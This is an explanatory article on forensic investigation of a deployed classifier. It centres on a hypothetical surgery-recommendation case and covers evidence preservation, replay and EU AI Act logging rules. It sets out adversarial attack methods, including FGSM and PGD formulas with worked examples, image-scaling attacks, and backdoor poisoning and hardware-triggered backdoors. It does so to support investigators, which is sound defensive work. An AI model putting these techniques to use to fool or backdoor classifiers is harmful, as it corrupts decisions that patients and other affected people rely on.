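# Testing a deployed classifier with adversarial samples and checking its logged inputs for adversarial perturbations

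## Adversarial samples and the investigation of a suspicious decision

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or photographs into a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial sample is an input that someone has altered, usually only slightly, to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Much research covers how to make such inputs and how to build classifiers that resist them. Far less covers how to find out whether an altered input caused a decision that looks wrong after a classifier is in daily use.

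### The surgery case

*On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (Edwards, McCullough and colleagues, 2022; written for a 2021 conference) works through a hypothetical case of this kind. Medical staff use a classifier that takes in a patient's age, symptoms, quality of life, medical and family history and test results, and recommends microsurgery, radiosurgery or observation alone. The recommendations are good for a time, then suddenly turn bad. The staff are confused, and several patients die.

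Edwards and colleagues list six hypotheses for the investigator to consider. Three involve malice. Somebody may have replaced the whole model, in which case the system logs might still contain the download command, or poisoned it gradually, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. The model may also have been malicious from the start, with the harmful part dormant. The other three are ordinary engineering problems: a software library update, a bug in the data preparation code, or new input features that made the model less accurate.

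Adversarial samples are not on that list but appear later among techniques that may help, along with a malware scan, plots that reveal noisy data, and tools that explain a model's outputs. The advice is to first attack the model with well-known algorithms to see how sensitive it is to adversarial samples. If it is vulnerable, the investigator may then "test logged input vectors to check if they are adversarial as well". A logged input is the stored record of what the classifier received for a past decision.

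Edwards and colleagues spend only two sentences on testing a model with adversarial samples and checking its logged inputs for perturbations. They don't name a particular algorithm, set a threshold at which a model counts as vulnerable, describe a procedure for testing a logged input, or give an error rate for either step. They acknowledge that the exact methods still need to be established.

The two checks are also better suited to investigating why the classifier gave a particular answer for one patient than to explaining a sudden run of bad recommendations. One altered record produces one wrong recommendation, so tampering would explain a run only if someone altered many records or controlled a point through which all of them passed. A replaced model or a broken preprocessing step would explain the same run with a single event.

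### Where the advice sits in AI forensics

Edwards and colleagues are adding to the field of AI forensics. *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics* (Baggili and Behzadan, 2019) gave the field its first working definition: the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Under this definition, an investigation should establish the sequence of events, whether malice played a part, who is responsible and whether anyone could have prevented the failure.

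Their taxonomy has four branches. Training forensics covers the learning process, the dataset and, for systems that learn by acting, the training environment. Substrate forensics covers the hardware and software the model runs on, including memory bits flipped by cosmic rays. Application forensics covers the product around the model, including API usage logs, which may show attempts at manipulation. Model forensics examines whether the model is authentic, who made it, and whether it contains a hidden backdoor. The taxonomy has no separate branch for adversarial samples. Testing the model with them is part of model forensics, while checking logged inputs for perturbations depends mostly on application logs.

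Baggili and Behzadan also tie the field to the Daubert guidelines, which US courts use to decide whether to admit expert scientific evidence. A court considers whether the procedure can be tested and has been, whether it has a known error rate, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. The missing error rates in the two-step advice are therefore a practical problem. Omitting them also falls short of Edwards and colleagues' own principles of sound digital forensics, which include documenting all known errors and using procedures that give consistent results when repeated.

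Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, reduce the investigator's task to establishing whether the AI system caused the incident and, if so, why. In the surgery case, the log probably settles whether the classifier issued the fatal recommendation. Explaining why it did so is harder, and Schneider and Breitinger warn that the available answers may amount only to circumstantial evidence. Their work concerns systems that somebody built or changed to do harm. They leave out adversarial inputs because, they say, other researchers have studied them well. That is true of how to make and resist such inputs, but much less true of how to recognise one in an old log.

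The gap remained in late 2026. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) assessed how well existing forensic methods answer the questions an investigator might ask about an AI system. They rated established techniques as sufficient for finding out what a system did, but judged that linking its actions to a particular user's input requires new techniques of analysis. They also faulted the 2019 definition for leaving out AI that has not failed, such as a chatbot that helps someone commit a crime.

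### Scores, boundaries and gradients

Most classifiers compute a score from a list of numbers, such as the pixel brightnesses of a photograph or the measurements and coded answers in a patient record, and the score determines the class. In the simplest case there are two classes and one score, g(x), for an input x. The input goes into one class if g(x) is below zero and into the other class otherwise. With more classes, the classifier usually computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest score. The surgery classifier would compute three scores, one for each of its classes.

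The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier's output changes from one class to another. With two classes, it lies where g(x) = 0. A small change to an input can change its class only if the input is close to the boundary.

The gradient gives the direction in which the score changes fastest. It is a list of the rates at which the score rises as each input value rises. A linear classifier multiplies every input value by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so its gradient is the list of weights. A neural network's gradient has to be computed separately for each input, but this is routine because training uses the same calculus. Someone who has the gradient knows which values to change, and in which direction, to push an input towards the boundary. Many attack algorithms, which search for an adversarial sample against a given model, use the gradient in this way.

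### Origin and definition

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear classifier while keeping it readable. Lowd and Meek showed the same soon afterwards.

Modern adversarial samples date from two papers of 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper posted online four years later, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used gradients to get malicious PDF files past detectors, including neural networks. They treated the attack as an optimisation problem, searching within a maximum distance of the original for the input with the lowest "malicious" score. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) attacked image classifiers in a similar way and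 coined the term "adversarial examples". For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a barely visible change that produced a wrong answer. In one set of pictures, the network labelled every altered image an ostrich, although the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that linear classifiers, like deep networks, are vulnerable to adversarial samples. A hospital therefore cannot rule out adversarial samples just because it uses a simple model on tabular data.

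The definition goes like this. Let x be an original input with true class y, which the classifier gets right. Somebody adds a perturbation d to obtain

x′ = x + d.

The new input x′ is an adversarial sample if

- the size of d is at most ε (epsilon), the perturbation budget;
- the classifier no longer assigns the class y to x′;
- the true class of x′ is still y;
- somebody chose d in order to bring about the wrong answer.

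The first two conditions can be checked by computation. The third requires a judgment about the world, and the fourth requires a judgment about a person. Most of the difficulties described below come from those last two.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "radiosurgery" for a patient who only needs observation, and is generally harder. Older papers can be confusing because some authors call an attack targeted when it is aimed at a particular user or set of inputs. Biggio and Roli use the word in that sense, and call the errors sought by targeted and untargeted attacks, as defined here, "specific" and "generic".

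### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Whether d is small depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose every value in a patient record lies between 0 and 1, and someone raises one value by 0.03, lowers another by 0.04 and leaves the rest unchanged. The L-infinity norm of this perturbation is its largest absolute change, 0.04. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, 0.07.

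Which of two changes to an image is larger can depend on the norm, so a value of epsilon means little without the norm. In a 784-pixel image, the size of the handwritten digits used in many experiments, changing every pixel by 0.05 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 1.4. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives 1 in both norms. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 therefore allows the faint overall change and excludes the single-pixel change, while an L2 budget of 1.2 does the reverse.

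Limits on perturbations need even more thought for tables and text. If the scale from 0 to 1 stands for ages from 0 to 100, an epsilon of 0.05 lets a patient's age change by five years, which may be trivial for one diagnosis and decisive for another. For spam, Biggio and colleagues suggest limiting the number of words an attacker may change, since too many changes would ruin the message. They also note that real inputs restrict an attacker in ways that no norm captures. For instance, an attacker can't feasibly remove content from a malicious PDF, and adding content may change several features at once. Medical records have similar restrictions, because the age has to agree with the date of birth.

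### What the investigator can reach

How much an investigator can do depends on access. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access means having its logs and deployment records but not its weights. Black-box access means having only its inputs and outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses much the same three categories to organise a process model for investigations.

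Suppose the hospital rents its surgery classifier from a vendor. The vendor has white-box access and can compute gradients directly. The hospital has the logged inputs, but it has to attack the model through its normal interface or attack a surrogate model, which is a copy or approximation of the real one. An outside regulator may start with only the recommendations and whatever the vendor and hospital share. Both checks are easiest for a party that has both the weights and the logs, which here requires the vendor and hospital to cooperate.

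"Grey box" has other meanings in the literature. Schneider and Breitinger use it for a compiled model whose activity in memory the investigator can watch. Biggio and Roli use it to describe the attacker, who typically knows which features the classifier uses and what kind of algorithm it is, but doesn't have the training data or the weights. The attacker's access can differ from the investigator's. For example, an insider at the vendor may have had the weights even though the hospital's investigator doesn't.

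### Detectors and their two error figures

The second check needs a detector, a test that labels an input, or a set of inputs, as adversarial or not. Two rates measure how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary inputs it flags. If a detector flags 180 of 200 adversarial inputs and 50 of 1,000 ordinary ones, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 5%.

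A detector's detection rate and false positive rate mean little separately. For example, a detector that flags every input has a perfect detection rate. Even together, the two rates don't give the probability that a flagged input is adversarial, because that also depends on how common adversarial inputs are in the log.

An experiment by Schneider and Breitinger shows why the false positives matter, although it concerned malicious models rather than altered inputs. They trained image networks for a drone that films football matches. The malicious networks had learned to recognise the jersey number of one player, whom the drone was to attack, and the test looked for internal features that responded to that number. In an easy version, the benign networks only had to tell the referee from everyone else. None of their features responded to the number, so the malicious networks were easy to identify.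 In a harder version, the benign networks had to read other players' jersey numbers. Some of their features also responded to the target's number, so an investigator could draw a conclusion only by comparing the suspect network with a benign one. An investigator using a detector for adversarial samples needs a similar baseline, which is how often the detector raises the alarm on this classifier's ordinary inputs.

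### Hard cases

The definition is easy to apply in a laboratory, where the researcher made the perturbation and still has the original, but harder to apply to real cases. The table compares five such cases with the four conditions.

| Case | Small change to an original? | Decision changes? | True class stays the same? | Made to cause the error? | Adversarial sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary misclassification | No change at all | No | Yes | No | No |
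| Camera noise that flips a decision | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Edit that changes the true class | Sometimes | Yes | No | No, the new answer is right | No |
| Input with a backdoor trigger | Usually | Yes | Yes | Yes | By the wording, yes; usually a separate category |
| False value typed into a form | Varies | Yes | Depends on the value | Depends on the person | Sometimes |

An ordinary misclassification, in which nobody altered the input, can be hard to distinguish from an adversarial sample. The investigator normally has only the logged input, because the log does not contain any earlier, unaltered version. On a vulnerable model, a search that starts from an innocent mistake will often find a tiny change that restores the right answer. If we call the result x, the logged input looks exactly like an x′, since it is a small distance from x and has the same true class but the wrong label.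 But x did not exist until the investigator computed it. Finding a correctly classified neighbour therefore does not show that anyone altered that neighbour to produce the logged input.

Camera noise does perturb an original scene, but it causes errors less often than one might expect. Szegedy and colleagues compared crafted perturbations with random noise on a small network that classified handwritten digits. Crafted perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel caused errors on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images.

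A linear classifier shows why an adversarial perturbation can move the score much further than random noise of the same size. In a classifier with 784 input pixels and weights of plus or minus 0.1, changing each pixel by 0.05 moves the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92 if every change has the same sign as its weight. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.14. Noise can still flip the decision on an input that was already close to the boundary, and a system that handles millions of images will receive some of these. Noise is therefore a poor explanation for a flipped decision unless the original input was close to the boundary.

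An edit that changes the true class is a different kind of event. If someone adds a few pen strokes that turn a handwritten 3 into an 8, a classifier that then outputs 8 is correct. The document may be a forgery, but an investigator would look for the cause in the document's history. This assumes that people agree on the true class. They nearly always do for digits, but two competent surgeons may disagree about whether a patient needs an operation, and then it is unclear whether the third condition holds.

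A backdoor trigger is a pattern, such as a small mark in the corner of an image, that the model responds to because an attacker interfered with its training. An input that carries the trigger meets all four conditions as worded, but the literature distinguishes it from an adversarial sample. Biggio and Roli separate evasion, where the attacker can manipulate only the inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, where the attacker also influences training. A trigger exploits a weakness that somebody planted, rather than one that training left by accident. In the surgery case, finding a trigger would bring the investigator back to the poisoned-model hypothesis. If the investigator concluded only that the input was altered on purpose, the corrupted model would stay in service.

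False values in forms are the most important case for the surgery classifier, and only some of them make the form an adversarial sample. Suppose a clerk changes a patient's recorded tumour size from 8 millimetres to 30, and the recommendation changes from observation to surgery. A surgeon reading the same form would probably have recommended surgery too, so the classifier's output was reasonable and the problem is the false record. Suppose instead that the clerk changes a blood pressure reading from 142 to 143, and the recommendation changes in the same way. No surgeon would treat the patient differently because of that change. If the clerk picked the value because it changes the output, the form is an adversarial sample. A workable test is whether a competent person, given only the altered record, would still reach the right answer. Competent people will disagree about some values between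 these two extremes.

### Why the numbers do not show intent

The clerk who types 143 may also have hit the wrong key by mistake. The classifier receives the same record and produces the same output in both cases, so any test that uses only the record must return the same result for the mistake and the attack.

Definitions of an adversarial perturbation differ on whether they include its purpose. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) says that the perturbation has the goal of making the model give the wrong output. The formal statement in Szegedy and colleagues defines it only as the smallest change that produces a given label, regardless of who makes the change or why. This difference hardly matters in robustness research, because the researcher made the samples and knows why, but it matters a great deal in an investigation, where the question is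 what somebody did.

Staeves and colleagues describe a similar limit for models. They write that investigators can rarely tell from a model's behaviour alone whether someone introduced a property deliberately or whether it emerged by accident in training.

If a perturbation covers hundreds of pixels and shifts nearly all of them in the direction that most increases the classifier's error, it is very unlikely to be sensor noise, and an investigator can reasonably infer that a search algorithm produced it. A one-digit change in a form doesn't support that inference, because data-entry errors of that size are common. Even the pixel pattern shows only that someone ran a search, possibly an engineer who was testing the system and forgot to label the test inputs. The investigator needs other evidence, such as account records and the machine that ran the search, to find out who submitted the input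 and why.

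## Securing the right model and the right logged input

Suppose the surgery classifier recommended microsurgery for a patient in March, and an investigator starts work in June. The investigator can attack the current model to see how vulnerable it is and test the logged input to see whether it looks adversarial. These results bear on the March recommendation only if the model hasn't changed since March and the log holds the input the model received, and either assumption can be false.

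### Which model made the decision

The simplest check on a model is a hash, a short string that a standard algorithm computes from a file. Changing even one bit of the file changes the hash. If the vendor recorded the hash of the weights file at installation and the file the server loads in June has the same hash, the weights haven't changed. A deployment log with the date and hash of every version lets the investigator identify the version that was live in March.

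A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the vendor's master copy and the hospital's copy may differ for innocent reasons. Developers often compress a model or rewrite parts of the software before deployment. Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to look for packaged and compressed copies at both the organisation that distributed the system and the one that received it, because differences between the copies can be essential evidence. They also suggest checking backups, version-control histories and dated test and audit results. They consider established techniques good enough to find out whether someone replaced a model during deployment.

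Much of this evidence is paperwork. Staeves and colleagues applied their catalogue to the public file from the US investigation of a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car hit a pedestrian. Most of the 30 AI-related items in the file were policies, procedures and other documents. Only a few recorded the software's inputs and outputs.

If the hospital rents the classifier, the provider may update or retire the model without telling anyone. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with a fictional case in which a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The regulator can preserve only transcripts and the version names that the provider reports, and later learns that the provider has updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable and timestamped link between an observed behaviour and the exact model version, configuration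 and serving conditions that produced it. For a classifier, this could be a signed log entry containing the time, the output and the hashes of the input, weights and preprocessing code. The EU's AI Act does not define such a mechanism, and without one an outside investigator has to assume that the model under test is the one that produced the original output.

### What each party can collect

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's process model covers four phases of an investigation (collection, preservation, analysis and reporting) at each of the three levels of access. The table below adapts the first two phases to a classifier.

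| Access | What the investigator can collect | How to preserve it | What remains a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Weights, saved training stages, training data and settings, logs | Hash and sign the weights and datasets, record where the model came from | The same model may give varying outputs |
| Grey-box | Serving logs, stored inputs and outputs, configuration | Make dated copies of logs and settings | Weights and training data are out of reach |
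| Black-box | Inputs, outputs, response times | Keep transcripts, timestamps and the reported version | The provider may have changed the model |

Investigators of ordinary computers collect the evidence that disappears fastest first. Dehghantanha and Homayoun adapt this rule to AI with an order of volatility, which runs from the most fleeting evidence to the most stable:

1. the memory of the GPU or other accelerator that runs the model
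2. the full text that a language model received
3. network traffic in transit
4. the host computer's main memory
5. serving logs
6. document stores that the system searches
7. records left by AI agents
8. weights
9. training data

A plain classifier has no document store or agent, so its list of evidence is shorter: memory, traffic, logs, weights and training data. By June, the memory and traffic from March are gone unless someone had arranged to capture them. The weights and training data probably still exist, but the provider holds them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the evidence that best explains an incident is therefore often the hardest for the injured party to get. They present their workflow as a starting point, and nobody has yet evaluated it on a collection of real investigations.

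### Recovering a model that keeps learning

Hashes recorded at installation are little help if a model goes on learning after deployment. Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychiatry*, give the example of Apple's Face ID, which retrains on new pictures of the phone's owner. Each device then runs weights that exist nowhere else, and any stored copy may be encrypted. Their tool, AiP, recovers such a model from snapshots of the device's main memory and GPU memory. It works in four steps:

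1. AiP finds the Python program that runs the model. It searches the objects that Python's memory manager keeps track of until it finds one with the structure of a neural network.
2. From this object it reads the name, type and shape of each layer. The weights may sit elsewhere in memory, so AiP looks for blocks of data that match these descriptions. It discards blocks with broken pointers and blocks that the program had already released.
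3. GPU memory holds the weights as raw numbers without labels. AiP uses pointers from main memory to find where each block starts, and the layer's shape to work out how many numbers belong to it.
4. AiP builds an empty model with the same layers on the investigator's computer and copies the weights into it. Oygenblik and colleagues call this rehosting.

The evaluation of AiP covered 30 models trained on traffic signs, small photographs or film reviews, using three versions each of TensorFlow and PyTorch, the two main programming frameworks. The largest model had about 94.6 million weights. AiP recovered every layer and weight, and each rehosted model was exactly as accurate as the original. Recovery took under 11 minutes for every PyTorch model, and between 17 minutes and almost six hours for the TensorFlow models. Complete recovery of the weights and equal accuracy are together strong evidence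 that the copy is faithful, although equal accuracy alone doesn't guarantee the same answer on every input.

In another experiment, Oygenblik and colleagues took snapshots of two models every five minutes while the models continued to learn. Between the fourth and fifth snapshots, they began to feed in poisoned training images that taught the models a backdoor. The trigger's success rate rose from almost zero to about 98% in one model and 100% in the other, and the rehosted copies matched the running models at every snapshot. Because a model that is still learning can change this much within five minutes of a decision, a snapshot taken after the decision may not preserve the model that made it.

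Recovering the weights also allows better tests. In a simulated self-driving car case, a white-box test on the rehosted models found every planted backdoor and raised four false alarms. A black-box test on the same models missed every backdoor and took roughly 25 to 40 times as long, not counting the time needed for recovery. These tests looked for backdoors rather than adversarial samples, but a rehosted model also provides the gradients that many attack algorithms need.

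AiP needs a complete memory image, but secure enclaves (protected areas of memory) can prevent an investigator from taking one. It also assumes that nobody has disguised the underlying framework. When it works, it can also recover the input buffer, which holds the numbers that reached the network's first layer, not the camera's original picture. The same distinction matters for ordinary logs.

### What the log may contain

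An operator may keep an input in several forms, which allow different tests.

| Stored form | What the investigator can do with it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw file | See what a person would have seen, rerun the preprocessing, then apply all later tests | What the model received, if the preprocessing code is lost |
| Preprocessed vector | Replay the model directly and run detectors on the exact numbers | What the sender submitted, and whether preprocessing caused the error |
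| Compressed copy | Recognise the content and attempt an approximate replay | Whether a small perturbation was present |
| Hash | Confirm that a file found elsewhere is the same file | Everything about the content, if nobody finds the file |

For the surgery classifier, the raw file is the form as the clerk filled it in. The preprocessed vector is the list of numbers that software produces by scaling the age, coding the symptoms and filling any gaps. If the software replaces a missing blood pressure with the hospital average, the vector can't show whether the clerk typed that value or left the field blank. Some logs contain only a patient number that points to the current medical record. If a nurse has corrected the record since March, a replay in June uses data the model never received.

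Text has the same problem. A spam filter may convert a message to lower case and strip unusual characters before classifying it. A log of the cleaned text can be replayed through the classifier directly, but it may hide a change that somebody made to the original message. Replaying a log of the original message also requires the cleaning code.

Investigators can sometimes fill gaps in the log from other sources. Staeves and colleagues note that inputs may survive on the user's device, on the server, in caches or in network records. For example, the hospital may have kept only a hash of a submitted scan. If the investigator finds a scan with the same hash in the sender's mailbox, it is almost certainly the submitted file, and the investigator can run all the tests for raw files on it.

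### When the logged picture is not the picture the model saw

Most image networks accept images of only one size, so software has to shrink larger ones first. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) showed in *Seeing is Not Believing* that an attacker can craft an image whose content changes when it shrinks. In one example, an image 672 pixels wide and 224 high shows a sheep. A standard scaling function reduces it to 224 by 224, and the smaller image shows a wolf, which the network labels "White Wolf". Baidu's commercial image service labeled a similar sheep image "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

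This works because scaling can ignore most of a picture. To reduce 672 columns to 224, the simplest algorithm copies one column in three and drops the rest. If a picture shrinks by a factor of four in both directions, only one pixel in 16 counts. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the weakness to this uneven influence of pixels, and confirmed it in different scaling algorithms across three popular image libraries. If S is the harmless picture and T is the picture meant for the network, the attacker wants an image A for which

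A ≈ S and scale(A) ≈ T.

The fewer pixels determine scale(A), the more closely A can resemble S.

An investigator who has only the full-size image sees a sheep that the network labeled a wolf, with no visible cause for the error. If only the small image is available, it shows a wolf and the label looks correct. Both checks proposed by Edwards and colleagues can miss this manipulation. The attack doesn't depend on the network, so it would work even on a network that resisted every adversarial sample. A detector that examines the small image may find an ordinary picture of a wolf.

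The remedy is to put the full-size image through the original scaling step and look at the result. The algorithm, library and target size should match those of the deployed system, because the hidden image may not appear with different settings. Automatic tests can help with a large log. Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023), in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, reliably detected attacks that changed the whole scaled image, even when the attacker took the detector into account. Detection also remained strong when the attack changed only minor parts of the image.

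### How compression and rounding erase a perturbation

A small perturbation can reach the model but be lost when the system saves the input. Suppose a network receives brightness values between 0 and 1 with many decimal places, but the log rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, spaced 1/255, or about 0.0039, apart. If somebody adds 0.001 to a pixel that was exactly on level 128, the log rounds it back to 128. If all the changes are this small and the original pixels were on exact levels, the log contains the unaltered picture. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half levels, so some of it would survive.

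JPEG compression rounds more heavily. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, and rounds the amount of each pattern to a multiple of some step. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice. If the step is 20 and a perturbation raises the amount of a fine pattern from 4 units to 7, both amounts round to 0 and the perturbation vanishes. But if it raises the amount from 28 to 31, the original rounds to 20 and the altered amount to 40, so compression turns a difference of 3 into a difference of 20. Compression therefore doesn't reliably remove a perturbation or preserve its size.

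Whether compression matters depends on when it happens. If the system compresses a picture before classifying it, the log can hold the exact input the model received. If the system classifies the picture first and then compresses it for storage, the model may classify the logged copy correctly even though it misclassified the original. This could happen because compression erased an adversarial perturbation, or because a benign input was close to the decision boundary. The same problem arises with tabular data when the model receives a laboratory value of 7.46 and the log stores 7.5.

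### What the EU AI Act requires operators to keep

A log can meet the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and still be useless for replay. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records should make it possible to identify risky situations and, in Dehghantanha and Homayoun's summary, to reconstruct how the system functioned. In the text adopted in 2024, providers (Article 19) and organisations that use the system (Article 26) must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

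These articles do not generally require the input itself to be kept. Article 12 makes an exception for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a police database, and requires the log to include the input data that led to a match. A hospital could therefore have a log of times, model versions and recommendations that satisfies the Act but contains no patient data to test. Six months is also a short time to keep logs if the harm is discovered slowly.

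None of these duties applies yet in December 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. For AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates for providers and for the organisations that use their systems.

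The surgery classifier would probably count as a medical device and get the later date. It might also be exempt, because according to Legal 500, a high-risk system already on the market before its date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities have a separate rule. For now, whether an investigator finds a usable input depends largely on what the operator chose to keep and on any other law that applies.

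### Replaying the decision

Replay tests the model and the input together, by running the logged input through the preserved model to see whether the recorded decision recurs. For the March recommendation, the investigator could proceed as follows:

1. Compare the hashes of the weights, preprocessing code and patient record with any hashes from March, and note the software libraries and type of processor in use at the time.
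2. Run the raw record through the preprocessing, and compare the result with the logged vector if the hospital kept one.
3. Run the vector through the model, and compare the three scores as well as the recommendation with the log.
4. Repeat the run several times, then replay a few hundred routine decisions from the same week.

If the replay produces the same microsurgery recommendation, with scores that match to six decimal places, the investigator very probably has the right model and the right input. A matching recommendation alone is weaker evidence, since two versions of a classifier will give the same recommendation for most patients. A match also doesn't show whether the record is adversarial, because a tampered record, a record with a typing error and a genuine record that the model misclassifies will all reproduce their original scores.

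If the replay disagrees with the log, the routine decisions help to find out why. If many of them also differ, the likely cause is a different model version or a change in preprocessing. If only the suspicious decision differs, somebody may have corrected or altered its record, or storage may have erased a small perturbation. The input may also lie so close to the decision boundary that another computer classifies it differently.

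Computers can get different results from the same calculation because they round numbers as they go, so the order of the steps matters. *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) gives the example of a computer that keeps one significant digit. It calculates (7 + 4) − 5 as 5, because it rounds 11 to 10, but calculates 7 + (4 − 5) as 6. Different processors split up and order the additions in a network differently. On 75 combinations of hardware, the same image network and input produced up to 26 different sets of scores.

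In those experiments, repeated runs on the same CPU always gave the same outputs, but on GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs varied from run to run. The software times several ways of doing the same calculation and picks the fastest, which can change from one session to the next. TensorFlow has a setting that stops it from choosing by speed, but outputs may still differ between types of GPU.

These differences are usually far too small to change a decision. In one example from Schlögl and colleagues, an Intel processor labelled a picture "Shirt" with a confidence of 0.98742348, and an AMD processor gave the same label with 0.98742346. For a picture almost exactly on the decision boundary, the Intel processor gave "Shirt" with 0.50000011 and the AMD processor gave "Coat" with 0.49999996. Natural inputs rarely change label in this way. Schlögl, Kupek and Böhme (2021), in *Forensicability of Deep Neural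 Network Inference Pipelines*, searched for inputs on the boundary, and even among those the label depended on the processor for 48%, 12% and 3% of inputs on their three datasets.

An investigator can therefore compare the gap between the two highest scores with the variation between machines. If the machines normally differ only in the seventh decimal place, hardware may explain a disagreement when the gap is 0.0000001, but not when it is 0.2. Hardware is a less likely explanation for the surgery classifier than for an image classifier. In the 2021 experiments, a simple network without convolutions (operations that scan a picture for local patterns) gave identical outputs on all nine machines tested.

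An attacker can also cause machines to disagree. In *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025) constructed inputs whose label depends on which mathematical library runs the model. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) shows that someone who tampers with a model can make it label the same input differently on different GPUs. If a replay on the investigator's own computer gives a different label from the one logged, that is therefore not enough to conclude that the log is false. The next step is to repeat the replay with the original library and type of processor.

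Operators can make this easier by recording the hardware and saving scores at full precision, along with some of the network's intermediate results, which the 2023 paper recommends as reference points. Full-precision scores may also help identify the machine, since each of the 11 GPU platforms in the paper's experiments produced scores that no other platform did.

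## Attack algorithms used as tests

Once a replay has reproduced the March recommendation, the investigator can attack the model with the "well-known algorithms" that Edwards and colleagues recommend. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) describes five attacks as "well-known": the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its iterative version, projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool. All five need gradients, which usually require white-box access. An investigator without the weights can attack a surrogate model or use attacks that need only the model's scores or labels.

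These attacks search either for an adversarial sample within a fixed perturbation budget or for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's decision. A success is easy to verify by running the altered input through the model. Failure to find an adversarial sample is much weaker evidence that the model is robust. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) points out that computing an exact answer is generally infeasible, so testers rely on searches that can miss adversarial samples.

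### A classifier small enough to check by hand

Imagine a simplified surgery classifier that chooses between surgery and observation. It takes four values, each scaled from 0 to 1: age, frailty, tumour size and a growth index. Its score, with invented weights, is

g(x) = 1.2 × age − 0.8 × frailty + 0.5 × size + 0.3 × growth − 0.2

The classifier recommends surgery when the score is above zero. A patient with the values (0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1) has a score of 0.60 − 0.32 + 0.10 + 0.03 − 0.20 = 0.21, so the classifier recommends surgery.

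If every value can change by up to ε, the score falls most when age, size and growth all go down by ε and frailty goes up by ε. The total fall is ε × (1.2 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 2.8ε, so the score reaches zero when ε = 0.21/2.8 = 0.075. This is the smallest L-infinity change that reaches the decision boundary, and a slightly larger one flips the decision. No search is necessary because the classifier is linear. Answering the same two questions for a neural network requires one of the algorithms below.

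### FGSM and PGD

FGSM comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It uses the model's loss J, a penalty that training tries to make small and that grows as the model becomes more wrong. The attack computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

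For the patient above, a budget of 0.1 gives x′ = (0.4, 0.5, 0.1, 0.0). The score is now 0.21 − 0.28 = −0.07, and the recommendation changes to observation.

On a linear two-class model, FGSM finds the most damaging change that an L-infinity budget allows. In one of the original experiments, a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which FGSM raised to 99% with a budget of 0.25. A neural network's gradient changes from place to place, so a direction that increases the loss at the starting point may no longer do so halfway through the step. FGSM is a quick first test, but its failure to fool a neural network is only weak evidence that the network is robust.

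PGD takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each step as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y)))

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection, which moves any point outside the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For an L-infinity budget, it cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the patient's score goes from 0.21 to 0.098 after one step and −0.014 after two. The third step would bring each change to 0.12, so the projection cuts it to 0.10 and the score ends at −0.07, as with FGSM. The extra steps don't help on a linear model, but they let the search follow a curved boundary.

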